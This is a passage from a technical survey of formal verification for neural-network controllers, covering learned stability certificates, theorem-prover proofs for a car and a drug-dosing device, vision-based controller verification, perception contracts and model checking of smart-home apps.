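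For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training, and 95.6% of them were proved by the end. α,β-CROWN then proved the rest by splitting them further. The final check started from the training boxes and took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the previous best method.

### Training a controller and a contraction metric together

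Harapanahalli and colleagues apply the same idea to contraction. They train a controller and a metric, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and use CROWN's bounds to compute the training loss. A loss of zero proves contraction throughout the region, so no separate verification is needed.

Whether the tool can prove contraction can depend on how the contraction condition is written. In an example with one state, the tool computes a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for one formula and −5 to 0 for an algebraically equivalent one. Only the second range proves contraction. The first is too wide because the tool loses the links between repeated appearances of the same variable, as in the earlier example of a shrinking set that appeared to grow.

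For n state variables, the bounds form an n × n matrix whose entries are ranges, and every matrix within those ranges must satisfy the condition. There are 2^(n²) combinations of endpoints to check, or about 10³⁰ for ten variables. A theorem about such matrices reduces the number to 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten variables.

Training a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables took 644 seconds with this method. The region covers positions within 10 units of the origin in each direction, velocities of up to 5, and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. The controller can follow any flight plan the quadrotor can physically fly. If the plan stays far enough inside the region, a quadrotor that starts close to the plan is guaranteed to approach it throughout the flight.

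How close to the plan the drone must start depends on the metric. The paper gives a simple rule in ordinary distance. With a = 1 and b = 50, the drone's initial error can be at most √(1/50), or 14%, of the plan's distance from the region's edge. The region is narrowest in roll and pitch, which are limited to 22.5 degrees (0.39 radians), so the rule covers an initial error of at most about 0.056. For an error in position alone, that is less than 6 centimetres if the units are metres. A calculation that uses the full metric could guarantee safety for larger initial errors, but it requires finding shortest paths, which is hard.

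In simulations, 100 drones started from random points in the region and converged to the plan. Some left the region on the way, which the proof does not rule out. The method also does not limit the control inputs, although real motors have limits.

### Where certificates fail

Sometimes training finds no certificate. An earlier method produced one for a planar vertical-takeoff aircraft, but another team found an error in the implementation, and training no longer worked once they corrected it. Shi and colleagues later succeeded on this system, but they warn that verification can still fail after their training. When it fails, an engineer does not know whether the controller is unstable, the certificate network is too simple or the bounds are too loose.

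A valid certificate can also guarantee almost nothing. The Lyapunov condition applies only where V(x) < ρ, so a function that is at least ρ almost everywhere passes the check but covers only a tiny region. Shi and colleagues add a term to the training loss to prevent this. The table shows the share of the box D that each of their regions of attraction covers, calculated by dividing the volume they report by the volume of the box.

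| System | State variables | Verification time | Share of the box | Width of a box with the same volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1.8 seconds | 88% | 94% of the full width |
| Path-following vehicle, larger steering limit | 2 | 3 seconds | 58% | 76% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 2.7 seconds | 8% | 54% |
| Planar quadrotor, exact state | 6 | 49 seconds | 1% | 46% |
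| Planar quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 0.8 hours | 0.1% | 43% |

Volume exaggerates the decline, because a region half as wide as the box in each of eight directions fills only 0.4% of it. Volume also exaggerates progress: on the last system, the new region has 164 times the volume of the previous best but is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The box for that system is also small, with no variable ranging beyond ±0.63.

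Extra state variables also slow down the proof. For the eight-variable quadrotor, α,β-CROWN went through 2.7 billion cases, and without the boxes from training, it ran out of time after 12 hours. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, has only worked on systems with few variables, and that too many variables may make verification impossible.

Daggitt and colleagues raise a different objection, that a learned certificate is itself an opaque and unverified network. In cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, a verifier does check the certificate, but an engineer still cannot read it to understand why the system is safe.

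### Proving the physics by hand

For many machines, a person who understands the physics can write down the invariant. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof while a person guides it. It uses differential dynamic logic, a language for systems in which a program and physical motion take turns. A typical safety statement has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe

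The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". To prove the formula, the user proposes an invariant and shows that it holds at the start, that one round of control and motion preserves it, and that it implies safety. These are the same three conditions as for an invariant set, but they use symbols instead of numbers, so one proof can cover every braking strength and control period.

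Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d and can brake at a rate b. A suitable invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b), which means that the car can still stop in time. If the controller chooses an acceleration a for the next T seconds and the car does not stop during that time, the invariant survives if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

At 10 metres per second, with b = 5, a = 2 and T = 0.1, the car needs at least 11.4 metres. The proof works for any controller that satisfies this inequality, whether it is a formula or a neural network. For a neural network, then, only the network's output needs checking: it must satisfy the inequality for every d and v that the invariant allows. A network verifier can check this without a model of the car's motion.

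Daggitt and colleagues write the general scheme as

ψ(N) and, for every f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, W is the physical world, and Φ is the safety property of the whole system. The condition ψ connects the two halves of the proof. A network verifier proves the first half, and a person proves the second using a theorem prover.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* used this approach with KeYmaera X and NCubeV, a network verifier that accepts polynomial conditions like the one above. Daggitt and colleagues point out that only a pen-and-paper argument connected its two proofs. No program would have detected a mistake in copying ψ from one tool to the other.

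Vehicle is a language in which the user writes the property ψ once. Vehicle translates it into a loss function for training the network, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for a theorem prover. The 2026 version supports four general-purpose provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate the method in all four provers on a car that a crosswind pushes sideways. At step k the car has sideways position pₖ and velocity vₖ, and the wind speed is wₖ. The sensor reads sₖ = pₖ + eₖ, with an error eₖ of at most 0.25, and the wind changes by at most 1 per step. The network N uses the last two readings to correct the velocity:

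pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ + wₖ₊₁
vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + N(sₖ₊₁, sₖ)

The condition ψ applies whenever both readings are within ±3.25. It requires the network's output to differ by less than 1.25 from the simple rule sₖ − 2sₖ₊₁. If δ is this difference, substituting the equations into each other gives

pₖ₊₂ = (wₖ₊₂ − wₖ₊₁) − 2eₖ₊₁ + eₖ + δ

The old positions and velocities cancel. The terms on the right are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in size, and δ is less than 1.25, so the new position is always less than 3 units from the middle of the road. The next reading is therefore within 3.25 units of the middle, so ψ applies again, and the same argument holds for every later step. Marabou only has to check ψ, which involves two inputs and no time steps.

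Reachability analysis would be difficult here even with unlimited computing time, because the wind can strengthen by 1 at every step. The sets of possible wind speeds and car velocities therefore grow without end, and only the position stays bounded. The unlimited velocity is also a weakness of the model, since no real car can move sideways at any speed needed to counter the wind.

The theorem prover treats the network as an unknown function and accepts ψ as an axiom. An error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore invalidate the result without the prover detecting it. Daggitt and colleagues expect to reduce this risk with network verifiers that output proofs for the prover to check. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can already confirm that the network file is the one that Marabou verified.

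### A drug-dosing device

Their second case has a continuous-time plant, and they believe theirs is the first such proof in a general-purpose prover for a system with a neural network. A device gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network calculates each dose from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The drug concentration must never exceed a limit, C_safe.

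In the model, a dose D adds a concentration that rises, peaks and decays:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where V is the patient's blood volume and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The proof assumes that the device waits at least until one dose has peaked before it gives the next. The condition on the network is

current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ C_safe

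The proof is by induction on the number of doses. After a new dose, the concentration from earlier doses can only fall, and the new dose never adds more than its peak. The total therefore stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. With the paper's example values, kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, the peak is about 0.32·D/V, so the network's dose can be at most about 3.1·V times the gap between the current concentration and the limit.

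The peak involves exponentials, which Marabou cannot handle exactly. Vehicle therefore gives Marabou slightly pessimistic numbers. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and includes a check that these numbers are valid bounds. Marabou verified the condition for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

The proof guarantees that the device never overdoses a patient who fits the model, but not that it treats the infection. The specification requires only that doses be non-negative and keep the concentration within the limit, so a network that never gives any drug would satisfy it. Daggitt and colleagues trained the device's network on the specification itself, to show that some network can satisfy it.

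## What can be proved when a network interprets camera images or other raw sensor data?

The networks in the proofs so far take a few numbers as input, such as a distance and a speed, and a range for each number defines the set of inputs the proof must cover. A camera produces thousands of numbers at a time, and no formula defines which combinations show a pedestrian, so the set X in the property x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y has no formal definition.

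A standard example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A controller that received the aircraft's position and heading directly would have two inputs. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a controller with 128 inputs, the pixels of a greyscale image from a camera on the wing, shrunk to 8 by 16. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and nearly all of them look like static. A proof over all of them would fail, because no controller can steer by static. A proof over only the images that look like a runway would need a definition of "looks like a runway" in terms of the 128 pixel values.

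### Why robustness to pixel changes is a weak substitute

Local robustness defines X as the set of images whose pixels all lie within ε of those in a real image. This set doesn't match the images a camera would normally produce. A shadow might darken a quarter of the pixels in an ordinary picture of a runway by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which puts the picture far outside the set for a typical ε of 0.02. Katz and colleagues make this objection about lighting and skid marks. The set also contains fine speckle patterns that would appear only if someone had tampered with the image.

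Robustness doesn't imply accuracy either. A network that places the aircraft 3 metres too far left passes the check if it makes the same mistake on all the neighbouring images.

The check also ignores the rest of the machine. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying networks that locate key points in images, notes that most verification methods treat the network in isolation. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can make the results too pessimistic, because a vehicle moves smoothly and can often tolerate an occasional wrong estimate.

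### Splitting the proof between control and perception

Assume-guarantee reasoning gets further. It relies on contracts, each of which pairs what a component assumes about its inputs with what it then guarantees about its outputs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the statement that any system containing M and satisfying the assumption A also satisfies the property P. Let M₁ be the controller and plant, and M₂ the camera and perception network. The rule is

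⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

where ∥ means that the two parts run together and "true" means that nothing is assumed. The statement about M₁ is called the control premise here, and the statement about M₂ the perception premise.

Suppose a car is d metres from the centre of its lane and must stay within 0.9 metres of it. A network estimates the offset from camera images as d + ε, where ε is the error. At each step the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, while wind pushes the car sideways by some w of at most 0.2 metres:

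d⁺ = d − 0.5(d + ε) + w = 0.5d − 0.5ε + w

Let the assumption A be |ε| ≤ e. From anywhere in the lane, the next offset is at most 0.45 + 0.5e + 0.2, which is at most 0.9 if e ≤ 0.5. This proves the control premise for e = 0.5. If the network's error is also at most 0.5 metres on every image taken from inside the lane, the car never leaves it. The network only has to be accurate while the car is in the lane, but the argument is not circular, because being in the lane at one step guarantees an estimate accurate enough to keep the car in the lane at the next.

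The control premise took one line of arithmetic to prove. The perception premise still refers to "every image taken from inside the lane", so it still needs the missing formula. The split reduces the controller's requirements on the network to one number, which engineers can at least test.

### When the error bound holds only most of the time

The rule no longer applies if tests find that the error stays within 0.5 metres on only 99.9% of images. Suppose the network processes ten images a second. If larger errors occurred independently, the chance of a minute without one would be 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%, and the chance of ten minutes without one would be about 0.25%.

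One large error does not necessarily push the car out of its lane. If the car starts at the centre, an error of 1 metre combined with the strongest wind moves it 0.7 metres. A second such error in the same direction takes it to 1.05 metres, which is outside the lane. Consecutive images are nearly identical, and the low sun or wet road that caused the first error is usually still there a tenth of a second later. The chance that both images in a pair exceed the bound could therefore be closer to one in a thousand than to the roughly one in a million expected if errors were independent.

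The 99.9% figure also applies only to the test images, and a car on the road will encounter a different mix of images. So a proof that relies on a statistical claim about perception can support only a statistical conclusion, and even that requires assumptions about which images occur and how errors in successive images are related.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a network that has a small, well-defined input. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their GAN is conditional, meaning that the generator also receives a label, here the aircraft's sideways position and heading. Two further inputs, called latent variables, stand for whatever the label leaves open, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The method has four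 steps:

1. Train the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway.
2. Train a plainer network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original.
3. Attach this network to the controller. The combined network takes four numbers, so X is a box again.
4. Cut the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bound the steering angle in each cell for all values of the latent variables, and compute which cells the aircraft can reach next.

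As in the Hamilton-Jacobi example, the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Katz and colleagues proved that it does so from most starting positions on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. Their analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards. In some of those cases no controller could keep it within the limit, since an aircraft 10 centimetres from the edge and pointing 10 degrees outwards crosses it in about a tenth of a second. For an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and then stops changing. That region is an invariant set, so the aircraft never leaves it.

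Under the assume-guarantee rule, the proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera delivers. Katz and colleagues tested this assumption by using a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. The distances were mostly small, but an exact match is unlikely, and the proof does not cover an image that differs even slightly from every image the generator can produce. After their first results, they also narrowed the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. This is sensible, since a flawed image represents no real runway, and it hardly changed the measured distances, but it means that X was partly a matter of judgement.

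The controller is also unusually simple. Its input is an image shrunk from 200 by 360 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers, to 128 numbers. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, list this reduction among the simplifications that made the proof feasible.

### Emergency braking from images

Cai, Fan and Bak also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) solves the greyscale version completely. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second for about 12 seconds. The verifier divides the starting states into 10,000 cells. For each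 cell, it must either prove the car safe for every image the generator can produce or find a failing run that starts there.

| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Refuted | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | 2024 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | 2026 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | 2026 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

For many cells, the newer tool computes reachable sets forward to an intermediate time, computes backwards which states could still lead to a collision, and shows that the two do not overlap. This accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 cells proved safe, including all 2,669 that the earlier method had proved. Forward analysis alone proved another 2,208 safe.

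A third of the cells failed, mostly because the car started too close to the obstacle to stop in time at its initial speed. In the model, the brakes can decelerate the car by at most 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. Starting states from which even full braking would hit the obstacle fill about 32% of the grid.

The value of the result depends on the generator, which is poor. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, its images score 0.449 against frames from a simulator, which stand in for real camera images. Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a replacement, which they call a stochastic world model. Its latent variables are physical quantities such as the lighting, so a proof for a range of them covers a stated range of conditions, whereas a range of a GAN's latent variables has no clear meaning.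 On colour images the new model scores 0.823, compared with 0.489 for the GAN. The tool had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided colour cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in all. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either camera model to a real camera.

The colour result also required replacing the car's perception network. The benchmark's original network uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models, and verifiers handle attention badly. In about 10 GPU-hours, the tool proved 10 cells with an attention network of the original size and 120 with the smaller convolutional network that replaced it. But the attention network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

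Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. They argue that latent variables without physical meaning make the verifier consider far more images than the camera would produce. On four control problems over 20 steps, the computed range for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times as wide with a GAN as with their model. Their tool also splits the starting set along whichever quantity most changes the controller's actions. On a pole balanced on a cart, this cut the undecided share of the starting set from 21.88% to 8.18%. Akinwande and colleagues object that a camera model with one image per state leaves out the changes in light and weather that make the problem hard. The objection seems right for a car that drives outdoors, but less so for a robot in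 a room with fixed lighting.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois leaves images out of the proof. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a perception contract as a map M from each true state x to a set of allowed estimates, with two conditions:

conformance: h(x, env) ∈ M(x)
correctness: f(x, g(z)) ∈ R for every z ∈ M(x)

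Conformance (the perception premise) and correctness (the control premise) must both hold for every state x in a safe set R. Here h is the camera and network together, env stands for conditions such as fog, g is the controller, and f gives the next state.

The allowed error can differ from state to state. In the lane example, the requirement 0.5|d| + 0.5e + 0.2 ≤ 0.9 gives e ≤ 1.4 − |d|. The network may be wrong by up to 1.4 metres when the car is in the centre, but only by up to 0.5 metres at the edge.

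Hsieh and colleagues built such contracts for LaneNet, a lane-detection network, in a simulated electric car. They divided the car's positions and headings into up to 160 cells. In each cell, a linear fit to LaneNet's estimates on training images gave the centre of the set of allowed estimates, and an optimizer found the largest radius that kept the car safe. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, then verified the control and motion code with the contract in place of the camera and network. On separate test images, over 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the allowed sets in several of the smallest cells, and the share was higher when the tests used fewer types of road.

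The share was very low in a band of cells that included the lane centre. The proof required the tracking error never to increase from one step to the next. If a car has no tracking error, any wrong estimate breaks this rule, so the allowed radius shrinks to zero where the car is safest. Likewise, in the lane example without wind, requiring that |d| never increase allows an error of only |d|, which is zero at the centre. The choice of invariant can therefore make a good network look bad.

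Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the 90% as a probability that the car is safe. They sampled positions and conditions uniformly, but in real driving some are more common than others.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm narrows the states and conditions that a contract covers, and can find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

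In 2026 Miao and colleagues used contracts while the car is driving, when its true state is unknown. They invert the contract to compute all the states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. For example, if a camera puts the lead car 60 metres away and the error can be 8 metres, the controller brakes as if the gap were 52 metres. They tested this on simulated cruise control with standard vision networks, in 45 scenarios that had ended in safety violations. The correction prevented 33 of the violations and made trips only 2.8% longer on average. They learned the inverted contract from data, and they suggest that the other 12 scenarios failed because the true state fell outside the set it gave. If so, the same gap in the perception premise led to these simulated crashes and lane departures.

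### Other sources for the error bound

Many control methods assume that their bound on perception error is valid. *VISION-SLS* (2026) computes a path and a controller together and guarantees safety if its bound holds. In tests on a small racing car with a laser range sensor, it was safe in every run, compared with 93% of runs for an earlier method. But it calibrates the bound on data, so the guarantee depends on the quality of that calibration.

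Aviation engineers have long stated such bounds as probabilities. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapt a method from satellite navigation to bound the error when an aircraft's position and orientation are estimated from runway features in a camera image. The bounds are probabilistic, but they remain valid when some measurements have undetected faults.

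If the camera's optics and the exact shape of a target are known, equations determine where the target appears in the image. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) uses these equations to compute a set of positions and orientations that must contain the true one. The set contained the true one for all 100 simulated images from a landing aircraft. The sets were smaller near the target, because from far away many positions produce almost the same picture. This method comes closest to proving the perception premise, but it works for a marked runway and not for pedestrians, whose exact shapes can't be specified in advance.

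### Measured error rates

If the assumption about perception will be statistical anyway, the system model can include the statistics from the start. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. The method divides the possible states into a few ranges, runs the network on 11,108 labelled images, and counts how often each true state leads to each estimate. The resulting fractions set the probability that a simulated network makes each mistake. A probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The method needs no model of the camera and no access to the network's weights.

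Păsăreanu and colleagues list the fractions for position, where left and right mean more than 2.7 metres from the centreline:

| True position | Estimate: left | Estimate: centre | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Centre | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| Right | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |

The network is accurate when the aircraft is in the centre, where accuracy matters least. When the aircraft has drifted left, the network outputs "centre" about two-thirds of the time.

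The model draws each step's error independently, so the chance of making this mistake three times in a row is 0.681³, or 32%. If the light on that part of the taxiway causes the mistake, the real chance could be much higher.

The fractions also depend on conditions such as lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports TaxiNet's errors separately for bright and dark scenes. For one state, the network made 964 correct estimates in bright scenes and 499 in dark ones. It mistook that state for another with the same position but a different heading 48 times in bright scenes and 622 times in dark ones. Fractions calculated from the pooled counts would be wrong for both kinds of scene.

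### Deriving what perception has to achieve

Păsăreanu and colleagues start from the safety requirement and ask how bad perception can be before the system fails. The answer is the weakest assumption, written A_w, which satisfies

M₁ ∥ N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A_w

for every possible perception component N. Any stricter assumption would reject some networks that are safe.

In the lane example, the car stays in its lane against any wind if |0.5d − 0.5ε| ≤ 0.7, which means

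d − 1.4 ≤ ε ≤ d + 1.4

At the edge of the lane, where d = 0.9, the allowed error ranges from −0.5 to 2.3 metres. An estimate that puts the car 2.3 metres too far out makes it steer back hard and cross to the other side of the lane, but it stays inside. If the estimate puts the car more than 0.5 metres too close to the centre, the next gust could push it out of the lane. The fixed limit was 0.5 metres in both directions, even though errors outward are less dangerous here.

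Păsăreanu and colleagues model TaxiNet's controller and aircraft as a finite set of states and let the network's estimates of position and heading be arbitrarily wrong. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction. An algorithm marks every state from which perception can no longer prevent a violation. The sequences of estimates that avoid those states form the assumption that perception must satisfy to keep the aircraft within these limits. With three ranges for position and three for heading, an assumption about the estimates alone has 7 states. With 101 position ranges, it has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute.

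The analysis also produces requirements for individual images. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". The first two are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left.

TaxiNet's measured error rates are too high to meet this requirement. If position and heading errors are independent, as in the paper's probabilistic model, the network gives an acceptable estimate in that state only about 74% of the time. Any other estimate immediately causes a violation in the model. The model is coarse, since "right" covers everything from 2.7 to 8 metres, and the aircraft should seldom be in that state, but the perception premise is still plainly false for this network.

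Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the assumption about perception infeasible to prove. They propose using it as a monitor that stops the system when a sequence of estimates violates it. Model checking showed that the monitored system is safe. But the probability that the monitor has stopped the system approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. Stopping is acceptable when an aircraft is on a taxiway but not when it is in the air.

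### Vision-language and other foundation models

Some vehicles use large language and vision models, known as foundation models, which can have billions of parameters. The braking proofs slowed to ten cells in 10 GPU-hours with an attention network of only 1.7 million parameters. The Foundation Model Assurance Stack, a design that Zheng and colleagues proposed in October 2026, therefore places the proofs at the interfaces around such a model.

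The network only turns sensor data into a symbolic world model, which lists objects with their positions, movements and relations. Ordinary software plans from this list, and a verifier can check that software because safety requirements also concern objects and distances. A contract at the interface defines the vocabulary of objects, the units, the coordinate system and the time for which each entry is valid. It also states assumptions about sensor quality, delay and operating conditions, and requires an uncertainty estimate with each output, for example from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error limits from test data. When the assumptions fail, the component must report "unknown".

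Under the assume-guarantee rule, the proposal makes the control premise much easier to prove, but not the perception premise. Zheng and colleagues concede that sensor noise, perception errors and changed conditions inevitably pass into the symbolic world model, and that the contracts are not formal guarantees in themselves. If the model fails to list a pedestrian, the car can still hit that pedestrian, even if every entry has the right format, units and uncertainty and a verified planner keeps a safe distance from every listed object. An "unknown" report would help only if the system detected that the scene was unusual, and a missing object has no entry to attach a warning to.

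## What changes when many devices are connected in a network?

The cruise control proof assumes that every distance reading reaches the controller immediately. If the lead car sent its position by radio instead, the message could arrive late, twice or not at all, and it could come from an impostor. A proof covers only what its model allows, so a model of connected devices has to include these possibilities.

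*A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues, 2018) catalogues what can go wrong in a network of devices. Messages can collide, miss their deadlines or follow different versions of a protocol. Devices join, leave or change their software while the others keep running. Attackers can jam a link, replay an old message, forge a new one or tamper with a clock. In homes, automation rules from different authors can also trigger one another.

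Each additional device also multiplies the number of possible states. Twenty devices with four states each have 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. A program checking a million combinations a second would take 13 days to check them all, and more than 36,000 years if there were 30 devices. These figures don't include messages in transit.

### A smoke alarm, a door lock and a presence detector

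Model checking is the usual method for systems with finitely many states. The tool explores every state the model can reach and either proves that the property holds or returns a run that violates it.

Take an invented house with a smoke alarm, a motor-driven front door lock and a presence detector. The detector is a small neural network that infers from motion and sound whether anyone is home. A hub connects the devices and runs two rules:

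- When smoke appears, unlock the door.
- When the detector's output changes to "away", lock the door.

The property is that the door is unlocked whenever there is smoke and someone is home, apart from the moment the hub needs to react. The model has four yes-or-no quantities (smoke, a person at home, the detector's output and the lock), which give 16 states. The model checker doesn't have to analyze the neural network. It can let the detector output either answer at any time, which over-approximates every possible detector. It then finds this run:

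1. Someone is asleep at home and the door is locked.
2. Smoke appears, and the hub unlocks the door.
3. The sleeper has not moved for a while, so the detector's output changes to "away".
4. The hub locks the door.

Adding "if there is no smoke" to the second rule removes every such run. The property then holds for any detector, however inaccurate.

The owner probably also wants the door locked whenever nobody is home. This conflicts with the first property when there is smoke and the detector outputs "away", because the door should then be locked only if the house is really empty. No rule that uses only these two inputs can guarantee both properties unless the detector is right during a fire.

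The first property fails again if the link between hub and lock can reorder messages. Suppose the detector's output changes to "away" just before the smoke appears. The hub sends "lock", then "unlock". If "unlock" arrives first, the late "lock" command leaves the door locked during the fire. The new condition doesn't help, because there was no smoke when the hub checked. This failure appears in the model only if the model includes the contents of the link: nothing, either command, or both in either order. These five possibilities increase the number of states from 16 to 80. One fix is to number the commands and have the lock ignore any command older than the last one it carried out.

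### Deadlines and unreliable links

A timed automaton is a state diagram with clocks that all run at the same rate. A step can reset a clock, and conditions on the clocks determine when a step may or must happen. Tools such as Uppaal group the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many sets, so they can check deadlines exactly.

Suppose the door must be unlocked within 5 seconds of the smoke appearing. The hub sends "unlock" and repeats it every second until the lock confirms. A message that gets through takes at most 0.5 seconds, and the motor takes 2 seconds. If the first two messages are lost, the third leaves after 2 seconds and the door unlocks within 4.5 seconds of the smoke appearing. If three are lost, unlocking can take 5.5 seconds. The system therefore meets the deadline as long as the link never loses three messages in a row.

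Probabilistic model checking replaces this limit on losses with probabilities. If each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, all three timely messages fail with probability 0.1³, so the door meets its deadline with probability 99.9%. But interference tends to last. If a loss raises the chance of losing the next message to 50%, the probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. The detector can cause more failures than the radio. If the hub unlocks the door only when the detector outputs "home", and the detector misses a sleeping person in 2% of fires, it causes 20 times as many failures as a link with independent losses.

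Ordinary packet loss may be the least serious problem in a network of devices. *IoTSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports that Samsung's SmartThings home platform retransmits a packet up to 60 times. Even if each attempt independently had a 50% chance of failing, all 60 would fail only about once in 10¹⁸ cases. Flat batteries, broken devices and jamming are more realistic causes of failure, and retransmission does not help against them.

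When a model is too large to explore fully, statistical model checking simulates it many times and estimates the probability that a property holds, but does not prove it. By a standard formula, about 15,000 runs give an estimate within one percentage point at 90% confidence, whatever the size of the model. *ActivFORMS* (2019) combines this method with timed automata while a system is running, and its developers tested it on a network that monitors the security of buildings in Leuven, Belgium.

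### Smart-home apps

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) is one of two 2018 studies that checked real SmartThings apps. It translated the apps' source code into state diagrams. A thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels would together give 4,500 states, so the tool keeps the values that an app's code can set and merges the rest. In one app, this reduced the thermostat to two values, 68°F and everything else. According to *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification* (2022), Soteria uses NuSMV, a general-purpose model checker, to do the checking.

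Celik, McDaniel and Tan used Soteria to test 65 apps against 35 properties. Nine apps violated ten of the properties on their own, and combinations of apps produced eleven further violations. In one combination, smoke causes an app to turn on a light, the light causes a second app to change the house from "away" to "home", and that change causes a third app to lock the front door. In another, a leak detector shuts off the water when the fire sprinklers start. Soteria assumes that apps handle events one at a time, in the order the hub receives them, and it does not model forged readings.

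Nguyen and colleagues also modelled failed devices and failed communication. IoTSan found 147 violations in 76 configurations of 150 apps, 135 from interactions between apps and 12 from failures. One violation required four apps to interact. The results also depend on how people set up their homes. Five of seven student volunteers configured a thermostat app so that it would switch on the heater and the air conditioner together.

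IoTSan uses the model checker Spin in a mode that saves memory by storing a short fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. If two different states have the same fingerprint, Spin skips the second and may never reach the states that follow it, so a run that finds no violations doesn't prove that there are none.

*IoTGuard* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel) moves the check to run time. It modifies each app to request permission from a server before acting, and the server blocks any action that would violate a safety policy. IoTGuard caught all 12 violations in 20 deliberately flawed apps. In a simulated home with 29 devices and 65 apps from the market, it blocked 16 unsafe states. It slowed a single app by 17.3% and five interacting apps by 19.8%. Like Soteria, it does not cover forged inputs.

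Devices can also affect each other without exchanging messages, through the air in a room. For example, a heater may warm the room until another rule opens the window. Ding, Hu and Cheng built IoTSafe, a run-time system, to capture such physical interactions.

### Many routines at once

Commercial hubs let users write routines, which are short lists of commands, and several routines can run at the same time. Seven routines with seven commands each can interleave in about 7 × 10³⁶ orders. Menezes, Schuler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Knox* that checking even a single routine exactly is NP-hard, as is checking a neural network. Their tool gives up some precision to avoid checking every order.

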